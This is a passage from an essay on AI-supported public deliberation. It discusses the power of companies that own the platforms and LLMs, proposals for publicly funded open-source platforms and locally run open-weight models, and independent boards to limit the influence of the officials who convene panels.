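Their complaint about ownership applies to LLMs whoever uses them, because a union that relies on a company's model depends on that company as much as a ministry does. Weinberg, who is part of the movement for AI-supported deliberation, sees the same danger. A few AI laboratories and civic technology firms control most of the infrastructure. They can close a platform, change its terms or alter how it ranks comments, and so make decisions about public debate that nobody elected them to make. Weinberg compares this to privatising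 the machinery of elections. Public bodies often lack the staff to check what they are buying, and many waive their right to audit it.

Weinberg proposes that governments, foundations and international bodies jointly fund open-source platforms that anyone can inspect and whose managers answer to the public. The law would keep citizens' contributions within the jurisdiction where they deliberated and forbid companies from reusing them commercially without explicit democratic approval. International bodies such as the OECD would set minimum standards, as other such bodies have done for voting technology, and governments would hire people able to test whether tools met those standards.

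Money need not be the main obstacle in Europe, where Petit and Oleart count at least nine EU research projects on deliberative democracy that began between 2023 and 2025, with combined funding of more than €25 million. A harder problem is that an open-source platform may still send every comment to a private company's LLM. Governments can avoid this by running a model with downloadable weights on their own computers. Such a model should be good enough to translate drafts or sort comments, even if it isn't the best available.

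Public ownership would deal with the power of companies but not that of the officials who convene a panel. The Commission chose a question that left no room for refusal, and the Belgian panel's organisers replaced experts when members grew too critical. A public platform would therefore need a board independent of the government that uses it. Parties, unions and campaign groups could have seats on that board and a say over each panel's question and witnesses, which would introduce some of the missing conflict before the members arrive.
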